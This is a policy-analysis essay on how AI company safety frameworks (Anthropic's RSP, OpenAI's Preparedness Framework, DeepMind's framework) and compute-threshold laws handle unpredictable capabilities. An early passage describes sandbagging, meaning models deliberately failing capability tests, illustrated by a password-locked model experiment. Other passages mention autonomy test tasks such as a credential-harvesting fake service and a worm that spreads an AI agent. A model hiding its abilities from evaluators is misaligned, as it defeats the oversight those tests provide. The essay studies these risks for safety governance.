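Suppose a model would be dangerous with 30 times more effective compute. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every eight months. Together these multiply effective compute by about 3.4 in six months. A new technique that multiplies it by another 5 brings the total to 17, which leaves less than a factor of two for error. If a second such technique arrived and the gains multiplied, the total would be 84 and the argument would fail. A model that has finished training does not benefit from this growth, so new techniques are the main concern.

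METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had this form, though METR measured distance in hours of human work. The level it judged safe was about seven times the model's time horizon, and its worst-case projection was that the time horizon would grow fivefold over the next six months.

Inability arguments also assume that the model is not hiding what it can do. Shah and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own might fail tests deliberately. They describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to imitate a weak one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Reinforcement learning is a less dependable check because it cannot reward proper attempts that the model never makes.

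Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong but said they scale poorly, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability and that later ones will need something else. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that inability arguments about harm from misaligned models "may stop applying soon".

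Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, it has to argue that safeguards will contain the model or that the model will not misuse those abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that no well-established methods yet support such arguments, and that the stakes will probably be higher by the time developers depend on them. Developers could still use capability tests to detect when a model had gained dangerous abilities, but after that the tests could no longer show that the model was safe.

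## What company safety frameworks kept and what they reworded

Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to show a comfortable margin between what a model can do and what would make it dangerous. Anthropic (2023) already had a rule for the size of that margin in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, almost five months after Schaeffer and colleagues' critique appeared. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Because all three frameworks came after the critique, none can have kept a claim about sudden abilities from before it, though the companies could still have adopted one despite the critique.

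### Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic based its framework on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add no significant risk. A model at ASL-3 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level.

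Claude 2 sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, though too unreliably to be of much use. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how much more scale would make a model dangerous and that the next generation might be dangerous, so it would test periodically. This argument works just as well if abilities improve smoothly, because a developer can see steady improvement without knowing what level of ability is dangerous.

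Anthropic did not claim in its 2023 policy that abilities jump with scale. An appendix mentions "the emergence of dangerous capabilities", but only in the ordinary sense of their appearing. The closest Anthropic came to claiming unpredictability was to admit that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, which it gave as a reason to work hard at elicitation. Anthropic plainly knew the emergence literature but did not argue from it. The policy's page on testing links to Ganguli and colleagues' paper on surprising abilities and to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws.

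The tests were more specific than anything in the later versions. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that should each take an expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a counterfeit copy of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent to poorly protected computers. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 a try, and passing half the tasks would trigger the ASL-3 requirements.

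Anthropic chose the one-in-ten rule because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts passes a task about 65% of the time, and one that succeeds on 1% passes about 10% of the time. The rule can therefore detect progress well before the model is reliable. This is part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted from partial credit, although Anthropic adopted the rule out of caution.

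### How the buffer works

Developers train models in large steps, and serious tests take time, so a model can pass a threshold between one test and the next. To deal with this, Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also aim to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the capability level it was worried about.

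A model that only just avoids triggering the test can gain a factor of four before the next test, and the danger is a factor of six away. The remaining factor of 1.5 covers any training that continues while the testers work. Anthropic also planned to retest every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without new pretraining.

The remaining margin was small, and most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would have used it up on the tasks where they helped. Anthropic acknowledged that higher risk levels might call for a test at every doubling or a larger buffer.

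More basically, effective compute measures what goes into a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Limiting the increase in effective compute protects people only if ability also grows by a limited amount over the same interval. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. If the next fourfold increase in effective compute triples those odds, the model succeeds 14% of the time. If it multiplies them by 30, the model succeeds 61% of the time, even though the developer has followed the same rule.

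The buffer has the same problem. Suppose a 50% success rate would be dangerous. If the odds of success triple with each fourfold increase, a test with a sixfold buffer has to trigger at a success rate of about 19%. If the odds grow 30-fold instead, it has to trigger at about 1%. In ten tries, a tester would have an almost 90% chance of seeing at least one success in the first case, but only about a 12% chance in the second.

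To turn "six times less compute" into a test score, a developer needs to know, before any model reaches the dangerous level, how steeply scores rise with compute near it. A steep rise is manageable if someone has forecast it and can measure very low success rates, but an unforecast one defeats the scheme. Anthropic's buffer was itself a forecast that depended on the kind of steady growth that Shah and colleagues later called approximate continuity. Anthropic also suggested tracking effective compute through a model's loss on test text, so the rule would work only as well as loss predicts dangerous abilities.

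If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write new tests and change the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the threshold, the company would wait for the safeguards before resuming training. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (the model's parameters), and company leaders would consider deleting them.

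### Emergent in May, smooth in October

Anthropic's most direct use of the emergence claim came 13 months after the metric critique, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company wrote that "each new generation of models has emergent capabilities" and that this made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate. This claim is about unpredictability and does not require the abilities to arrive suddenly. Anthropic offered no evidence for it. The company concluded that researchers needed to do more work on how models could cause harm.

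Later in the same post, however, Anthropic wrote that the scaling laws that lead to dangerous capabilities would ideally be smooth, so that a developer could predict when a model would acquire them.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy. In a changelog entry for the same day, it listed where it had fallen short of the old rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not support confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being, since "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but said that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

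The May and October statements can both be true, because overall ability can rise steadily while particular new skills still surprise people. But Anthropic cited unpredictability when it called for more research, and smoothness when it explained why a missing safety margin did not matter much. It supported neither claim with a measurement of a dangerous ability. The October statement also shows how much the policy had come to depend on abilities not jumping suddenly.

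### From a buffer to an argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval in effective compute but made it a trigger for a full assessment. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered one. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no better metric. It extended the period from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

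Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to specify precisely how large a buffer should be. Instead, staff would informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise scores before the next round of evaluations.

Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now had to write a report arguing that the model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" would decide whether the argument was strong enough. If it was not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

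This change made the rules more cautious by shifting the burden of proof. The 2023 rules required Anthropic to act when a model passed enough tasks, while the 2024 rules required it to act unless it could show that the model was safe to treat as before. But an outsider could no longer tell from a score what the company was obliged to do.

The reason for testing changed too. Anthropic now wrote that it could not anticipate what protections models far beyond the current frontier would need, so it would measure capability regularly and adjust. It reserved the word "unpredictable" for one situation, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. It added a threshold for this, covering models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher or cause a dramatic acceleration in progress. By its estimate, effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024:

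4.2 (more computation) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, fitting two years of progress into one would multiply it by 35², or roughly 1,000. In this version of the worry, capabilities become hard to predict because the inputs to research change, not because of any property of scaling curves.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the longer interval's effect. At a threefold gain a year, improvements after training amount to a factor of about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. That difference is small on average, but OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, only the month before, and averages from 2018 to 2024 were a poor guide to how much a new training method might add in six months.

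Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025, neither related to how predictable abilities are. In March it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below, which it said added needless complexity. In May, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not depend much on such theft.

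### The end of the unilateral pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed the compute interval and the buffer in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, its safeguards, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, but it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

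Anthropic also separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but it said it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, and that commitment lasted through version 2.2. Version 3.0 replaced this with a commitment to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic will hold back until it matches them.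 Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a promise to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

Anthropic's policy has allowed exceptions since 2023, when the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In 2026 competitors' behaviour became central to the policy.

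Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. One company might be unable to implement some protections planned for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest security standard "currently not possible". It had also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected.

The last reason is the most relevant to the emergence debate. Anthropic's models had started passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models also become available before such trials finish.

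The ability grew gradually, through a wide range of performance in which nobody could say whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is almost the reverse of what people had feared in 2022, which was a dangerous ability appearing without warning. A sudden jump from useless to expert would have been more dangerous, but much easier to recognise as crossing a threshold. Gradual improvement helps a developer plan its tests, but it also makes any single threshold harder to defend.

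Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, explained the change more frankly in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting limits on deployment with a similar effect, and he did not think Anthropic should do either while others continued. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that neither a new danger nor a recent disappointment about regulation had prompted it.

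Karnofsky also wrote that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible per unit of "business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash. He is defending his own work, so his judgement that the new policy is better deserves some caution. His description of the incentives is more useful because it is not especially flattering to the company. It implies that Anthropic dropped the commitment when it could see that keeping it might soon badly hurt its business.

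Anthropic then revised the threshold for automated research twice in five months. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two alternative criteria. The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the rate of progress has doubled, AI has plausibly caused much of the doubling, and the trend points to further acceleration. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double that rate of progress would multiply it by 81.

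The doubling is relative both to the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and to the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold does not count as crossed. Anthropic admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". No test of a single model could show that the second condition holds, because someone has to watch a trend and judge what is causing it.

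The table compares the three main versions.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for testing | Anthropic does not know how much more scale would be dangerous | Anthropic cannot anticipate what protections much stronger models will need | Anthropic has to explain its models' risks and why the benefits justify them |
| Wording on unpredictability | Nobody can put a true upper bound on capabilities | AI that speeds up AI research could bring "unpredictable" advances | The announcement describes risks that "could emerge rapidly" as the technology advances exponentially |
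| Timing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold increase or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months, and when a release is "significantly more capable" |
| Buffer | Sixfold | No number; informal forecasts | None |
| What counts as reaching a threshold | For autonomy, passing half of a set of tasks | Failure to show that the model is far enough below it | Anthropic's overall judgement |
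| What follows | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Stronger safeguards or equivalent interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Planned safeguards; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as a description of how it would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks", and said it was becoming more careful as its systems approached general AI. Since OpenAI planned to forecast dangerous abilities, it must have thought it could predict them at least to some extent.

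OpenAI's framework rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or further develop one that still rated "critical". It planned to test again whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. DeepMind's first framework set the interval at a sixfold increase in effective compute, and also at every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like Anthropic, DeepMind said it would set its tests to give early warning, with a buffer to cover the gap between rounds.

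The three companies chose intervals of two, four and six. The table applies each interval to the invented model, which starts at 5% success and whose odds of success grow at a steady rate.

| Growth in the odds per fourfold increase in compute | After a twofold increase (OpenAI) | After a fourfold increase (Anthropic) | After a sixfold increase (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8% | 14% | 18% |
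| 30 times | 22% | 61% | 81% |

The choice of interval hardly matters if abilities grow slowly, but if they grow quickly, it determines whether the developer next sees a model that usually fails or one that usually succeeds. The companies set different intervals within eight months of each other, which suggests they were making rough guesses. No published measurement of a dangerous ability could have shown which interval was right.

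OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, described its subject as new capabilities that create risks of severe harm, and tracked three areas instead of four. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that as models became more capable, safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". Writers on safety cases had expected this shift from inability arguments to safeguards.

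OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the old "critical" level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would very likely threaten severe harm. The dispute is about which harms belong in the framework, so it does not depend on whether persuasive ability rose smoothly or suddenly.

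In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of company safety policies, thought the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he thought the framework was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had reserved a similar right in its footnote six months earlier.

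DeepMind also moved away from a fixed number. In its February 2025 revision, it said it would test its most powerful models regularly and set an "alert threshold", a score meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It could test more often or lower the threshold if progress became too fast for the alert to come in time. This is more sensible than a fixed interval because the developer can respond to how fast models actually improve, but it also leaves the developer to decide what counts as too fast. In September 2025, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

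### Why the policies changed

The metric critique explains very little of this. Anthropic does not mention it in its policies or announcements. If the company had come to believe that abilities improve smoothly and predictably, it would have had a reason to keep the sixfold buffer, which works best under those conditions. It dropped the buffer because it could not make the necessary predictions. The October 2024 remark about smoother improvement may reflect the critique's influence, but Anthropic cited no source, and METR and others were already observing smooth trends.

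Reasoning models may better explain why the compute intervals were dropped. Developers improve these models through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a rule based mainly on growth in pretraining would miss much of their progress. But reasoning models cannot explain why Anthropic's 2023 policy required separate tests every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining, because the first reasoning models appeared a year later. They might explain why Anthropic removed the fourfold rule in 2026, but Anthropic gave no reason in either the policy or the announcement.

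The texts are clearer about the burdens of testing and of stopping development. Anthropic said in 2024 that testing every three months had left too little time to improve the tests. In 2026, Karnofsky was concerned about the much larger burden of stopping development. The 2024 footnote and OpenAI's 2025 framework both mention competition, and by 2026 it was Anthropic's main stated reason for giving up unilateral commitments.

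Anthropic's most consistent explanation, however, is that it could not measure well enough. In 2024 it could not say how large a buffer should be, and in 2026 it could not say whether its models had crossed a threshold. This is plausible, because published forecasting methods still do not cover dangerous tasks. But poor measurement alone would not justify a weaker policy. A developer that doubts its measurements can test more often, leave a wider margin, or treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were needed. To justify dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic also had to argue that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. That argument is about rivals and governments, and does not depend on how well abilities can be forecast.

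All three companies still test their models for dangerous abilities and still name levels that call for stronger safeguards. But they have removed most of the numbers that outsiders could use to check whether they kept their commitments. In 2024 Anthropic could report that it had finished a round of tests three days late, because its policy set a three-month limit. Outsiders can't establish in the same way that the company was late to notice a "significantly more capable" model.

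## How governments and international reports treat unpredictable capabilities

Governments wrote a number into law for the amount of computation used to train a model, while companies were removing numbers from their safety policies. Governments had discussed unpredictable abilities at length before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which took place six months after Schaeffer and colleagues published their critique.

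### The Bletchley papers

The summit's main background paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covers the dispute in one paragraph. It accepts that average performance over many tasks improves fairly predictably with scale, but says that performance on specific real-world problems is much harder to predict. It cites Wei and colleagues on cases in which models showed no improvement up to a certain scale and then improved suddenly, and notes that the interpretation of these cases is contested, citing Schaeffer and colleagues. It then states that, in any case, nobody can yet reliably predict which specific abilities a model will gain from more computation and data.

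The writers therefore presented unpredictability as a finding, although they treated sharpness as disputed. That was reasonable in October 2023, but they gave no source for the finding. They also illustrated the passage with one of Wei and colleagues' graphs of sudden jumps. They wrote that people often discover surprising abilities that tests before release had missed, but their example shows a surprising inability, because it is a study in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used these points to argue for more research, and the paper does not represent government policy.

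*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a companion paper from the UK's Government Office for Science, also calls emergence contested, but describes a different objection. Some experts thought that models were only following instructions and matching patterns in their training data. This matters less for safety than it seems to, because a model that imitates a dangerous skill well enough is still dangerous. The paper then argues that detailed predictions will be difficult for as long as many experts interpret new abilities as emergent. This argument is weak, because experts' interpretations do not make a model harder to predict. The paper makes a better point when it says that people inside AI companies may know more about the next generation of models than outsiders do. Governments can reduce this kind of unpredictability by requiring companies to report what they know.

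A roundtable at the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit discussed "unpredictable 'leaps'" in ability as models grow. According to the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought future systems would very likely keep surprising people, including their creators. They also expected models to connect to other systems in too many ways for anyone to anticipate the results. They concluded that developers must test new models rigorously and in secure conditions. The summary does not mention the dispute over whether jumps in ability result from the choice of metric, but neither reason for testing depends on how that dispute is resolved.

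The UK government used similar wording to justify a new public body. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the institute the job of testing new types of AI and researching how to keep people safe during "fast and unpredictable progress". The government also asked companies for voluntary policies, and *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes firms stating in advance at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

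### Two editions of the international report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international report on the evidence, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report*, the report covers biased outputs, privacy and AI-enabled threats, and discusses how hard it is for policymakers to manage AI's unpredictable progress. After the writers had finished in December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had done far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and science. The results were an example of this unpredictability, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. Much of the improvement came from a new training method, so the debate about how abilities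 change with pretraining scale had little bearing on it.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. "Emerging" has its everyday meaning here. Bengio argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The 2025 edition treated unpredictability as one of the difficulties policymakers faced, while the 2026 edition gave uncertainty as part of the reason for its choice of subject. Uncertainty is a good reason to gather evidence about frontier models, but it does not show which models a government should regulate.

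### What the laws require

Lawmakers did have to decide which models to regulate, and they used training computation to do it.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold |
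| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | State officials must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027 |

The EU law presumes that a model above its threshold for training computation has "high-impact capabilities". According to its preamble, training computation is one approximation of what a model can do, and people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after its release. Shevlane and colleagues had described this capability overhang.

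The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, addresses unpredictability more directly, and probably more sensibly, than any other official text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes an early draft that required companies to investigate their models' risks and explain how they would reduce them. The final version, from July 2025, also asks for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

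California's legislators relied much less on unpredictability. They wanted the largest developers to be open about severe risks, but acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose such risks and require further legislation. Neither law cites the metric critique, though laws rarely cite research papers.

### What a compute threshold assumes

Training computation is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), thresholds rely on scaling laws to pick out potentially dangerous models for closer attention. But scaling laws relate computation only to loss, so a regulator also has to assume that loss gives some indication of abilities, and that abilities give some indication of harm.

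The threshold works if few dangerous models fall below it, so the regulator does not need to forecast each ability. If a dangerous ability always appeared suddenly at a known scale, lawmakers could set the threshold just under that scale. If it improves gradually, as Schaeffer and colleagues' critique suggests, there is no obvious place to set the threshold, and lawmakers have to decide how much ability is too much. If it appears suddenly at an unknown scale, they can only set a low threshold without knowing whether it is low enough.

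The relationship also has to last. Suppose that in October 2023 a model needed 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous ability. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the computation needed each year, while Shah and colleagues cited a halving every eight months. Over the 38 months to December 2026, the requirement would fall by a factor of 9 on the first estimate and 27 on the second:

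10^26 / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A model with this ability would now be far below California's threshold and, on the second estimate, below the EU's as well.

### Hooker's and Caputo's objections

The best-known case against these thresholds came from Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere and had reviewed the Bletchley discussion paper. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. A justification would have to show how risk changes with scale, and she thought the record of such predictions was poor. She cited, among other evidence, the 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on why scores on specific tasks are so hard to forecast.

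Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold of 10^26 partly because nobody could predict which models would be dangerous. Hooker argued that this unpredictability made any threshold indefensible. Both arguments have some force, because uncertainty about which models are dangerous is a reason to examine more of them, but it also makes any particular cutoff hard to defend.

Hooker also showed how quickly small models were improving. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon, with 180 billion. These comparisons are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence against using computation to compare models of the same period, because the winning small models were usually newer and had better training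 data.

The American threshold for biological models illustrates her point about arbitrary numbers. One model had already exceeded it sixfold, apparently without being much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training material.

Her alternative was a threshold that moves each year to catch a fixed percentile of new models, together with an index based on several measures of risk. The moving threshold would stay current, but if half of one year's models were dangerous, a rule that caught only the top tenth would miss most of the dangerous ones.

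Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, based his objection on reasoning models. As long as companies improved models mainly through larger pretraining runs, regulators could watch a few rich firms buying scarce chips and roughly predict what each run would produce. Caputo argued that this would stop working if the gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. The EU law counts the "cumulative" computation used in training, and he thought regulators would have to interpret that word quite broadly to cover the new methods.

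Caputo relied partly on press reports from late 2024 that pretraining was running out of useful data. Later reporting weakens that part of his argument. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 had used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, but attributed the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Caputo's main point holds even if pretraining continues to grow, because pretraining is no longer the only large source of improvement.

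### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Koessler and colleagues call training computation "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend that regulators use it only as an initial filter to decide which models need scrutiny. Tests of what a model can do would then largely determine what safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise describe compute thresholds as one tool among many, to be used alongside capability thresholds.

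Using a computation threshold as a filter for deciding which models must be tested addresses the complaint that computation is a poor measure of danger, but only for models above the threshold. The developer of a harmless model above it runs some unnecessary tests, but nobody has to run the tests that would reveal that a model below it is dangerous.

Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add false alarms, which may already be increasing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators could therefore examine many unremarkable models while missing some capable ones trained with less computation.

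A capable model can stay below the threshold in several ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. Users can also spend more computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that regulators cannot simply add this computation to the total, because the same model would then fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. The paper suggests a second, lower training threshold for some systems. It also notes that extra computation during use eventually stops helping, which limits how much it can improve a weak model.

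Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a promising metric. It would correct some of the drift, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it would be hard to apply. From 2023, the company used effective compute to decide when to run its own tests, but it had dropped the metric from its policy by 2026.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, gave the critics a concrete example in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many of them far fewer, according to the Chinese news site IT之家.

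These models would not trigger the duty in California's SB 53 to publish a report on each new frontier model. But one model above the threshold is enough to bring its developer under the law, and a developer of Anthropic's size must then publish a safety framework. In this respect SB 53 is better designed than a rule that applies only model by model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of the Claude models, though "far fewer" than 10^26 could mean fewer than 10^25. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold.

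The disclosure covers only "most" of Anthropic's models, which include small ones, so the most dangerous could still be above 10^26. If they are, the threshold still catches them. But regulators can no longer infer that a model below 10^26 is well behind the frontier, and to catch models that are below the threshold but close to the frontier, they would need evidence about the models' abilities.

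The companies hold much of that evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it can be to make public. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A government that wanted to replace compute thresholds with capability tests would need the legal power to see such evidence itself.

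## Public capability trends before and after reasoning models

Outsiders cannot see most of what AI companies know about their models, but they can follow how public models score on public tests. Those scores cover the arrival of reasoning models, which partly tests the 2022 claims. OpenAI previewed o1, the first public reasoning model, in September 2024 and released it in full that December. The company had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems at length, so the model used far more computation on each answer. Other developers soon trained models the same way.

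The three claims about emergence lead to different expectations. If abilities appear sharply, scores should jump between the last ordinary models and the first reasoning models. If earlier models do not show what later ones can do, a trend fitted to scores from before late 2024 should fail to predict later scores. If forecasters were surprised, their published forecasts should have been too low. A chart of capabilities can't show whether they were.

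The test is imperfect because the 2022 claim was about scale, whereas reasoning models came from a new training method and more computation per answer. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of that year.

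### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The fullest public study of whether progress sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. Epoch AI used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

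It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a barely noticeable speed-up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its average error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

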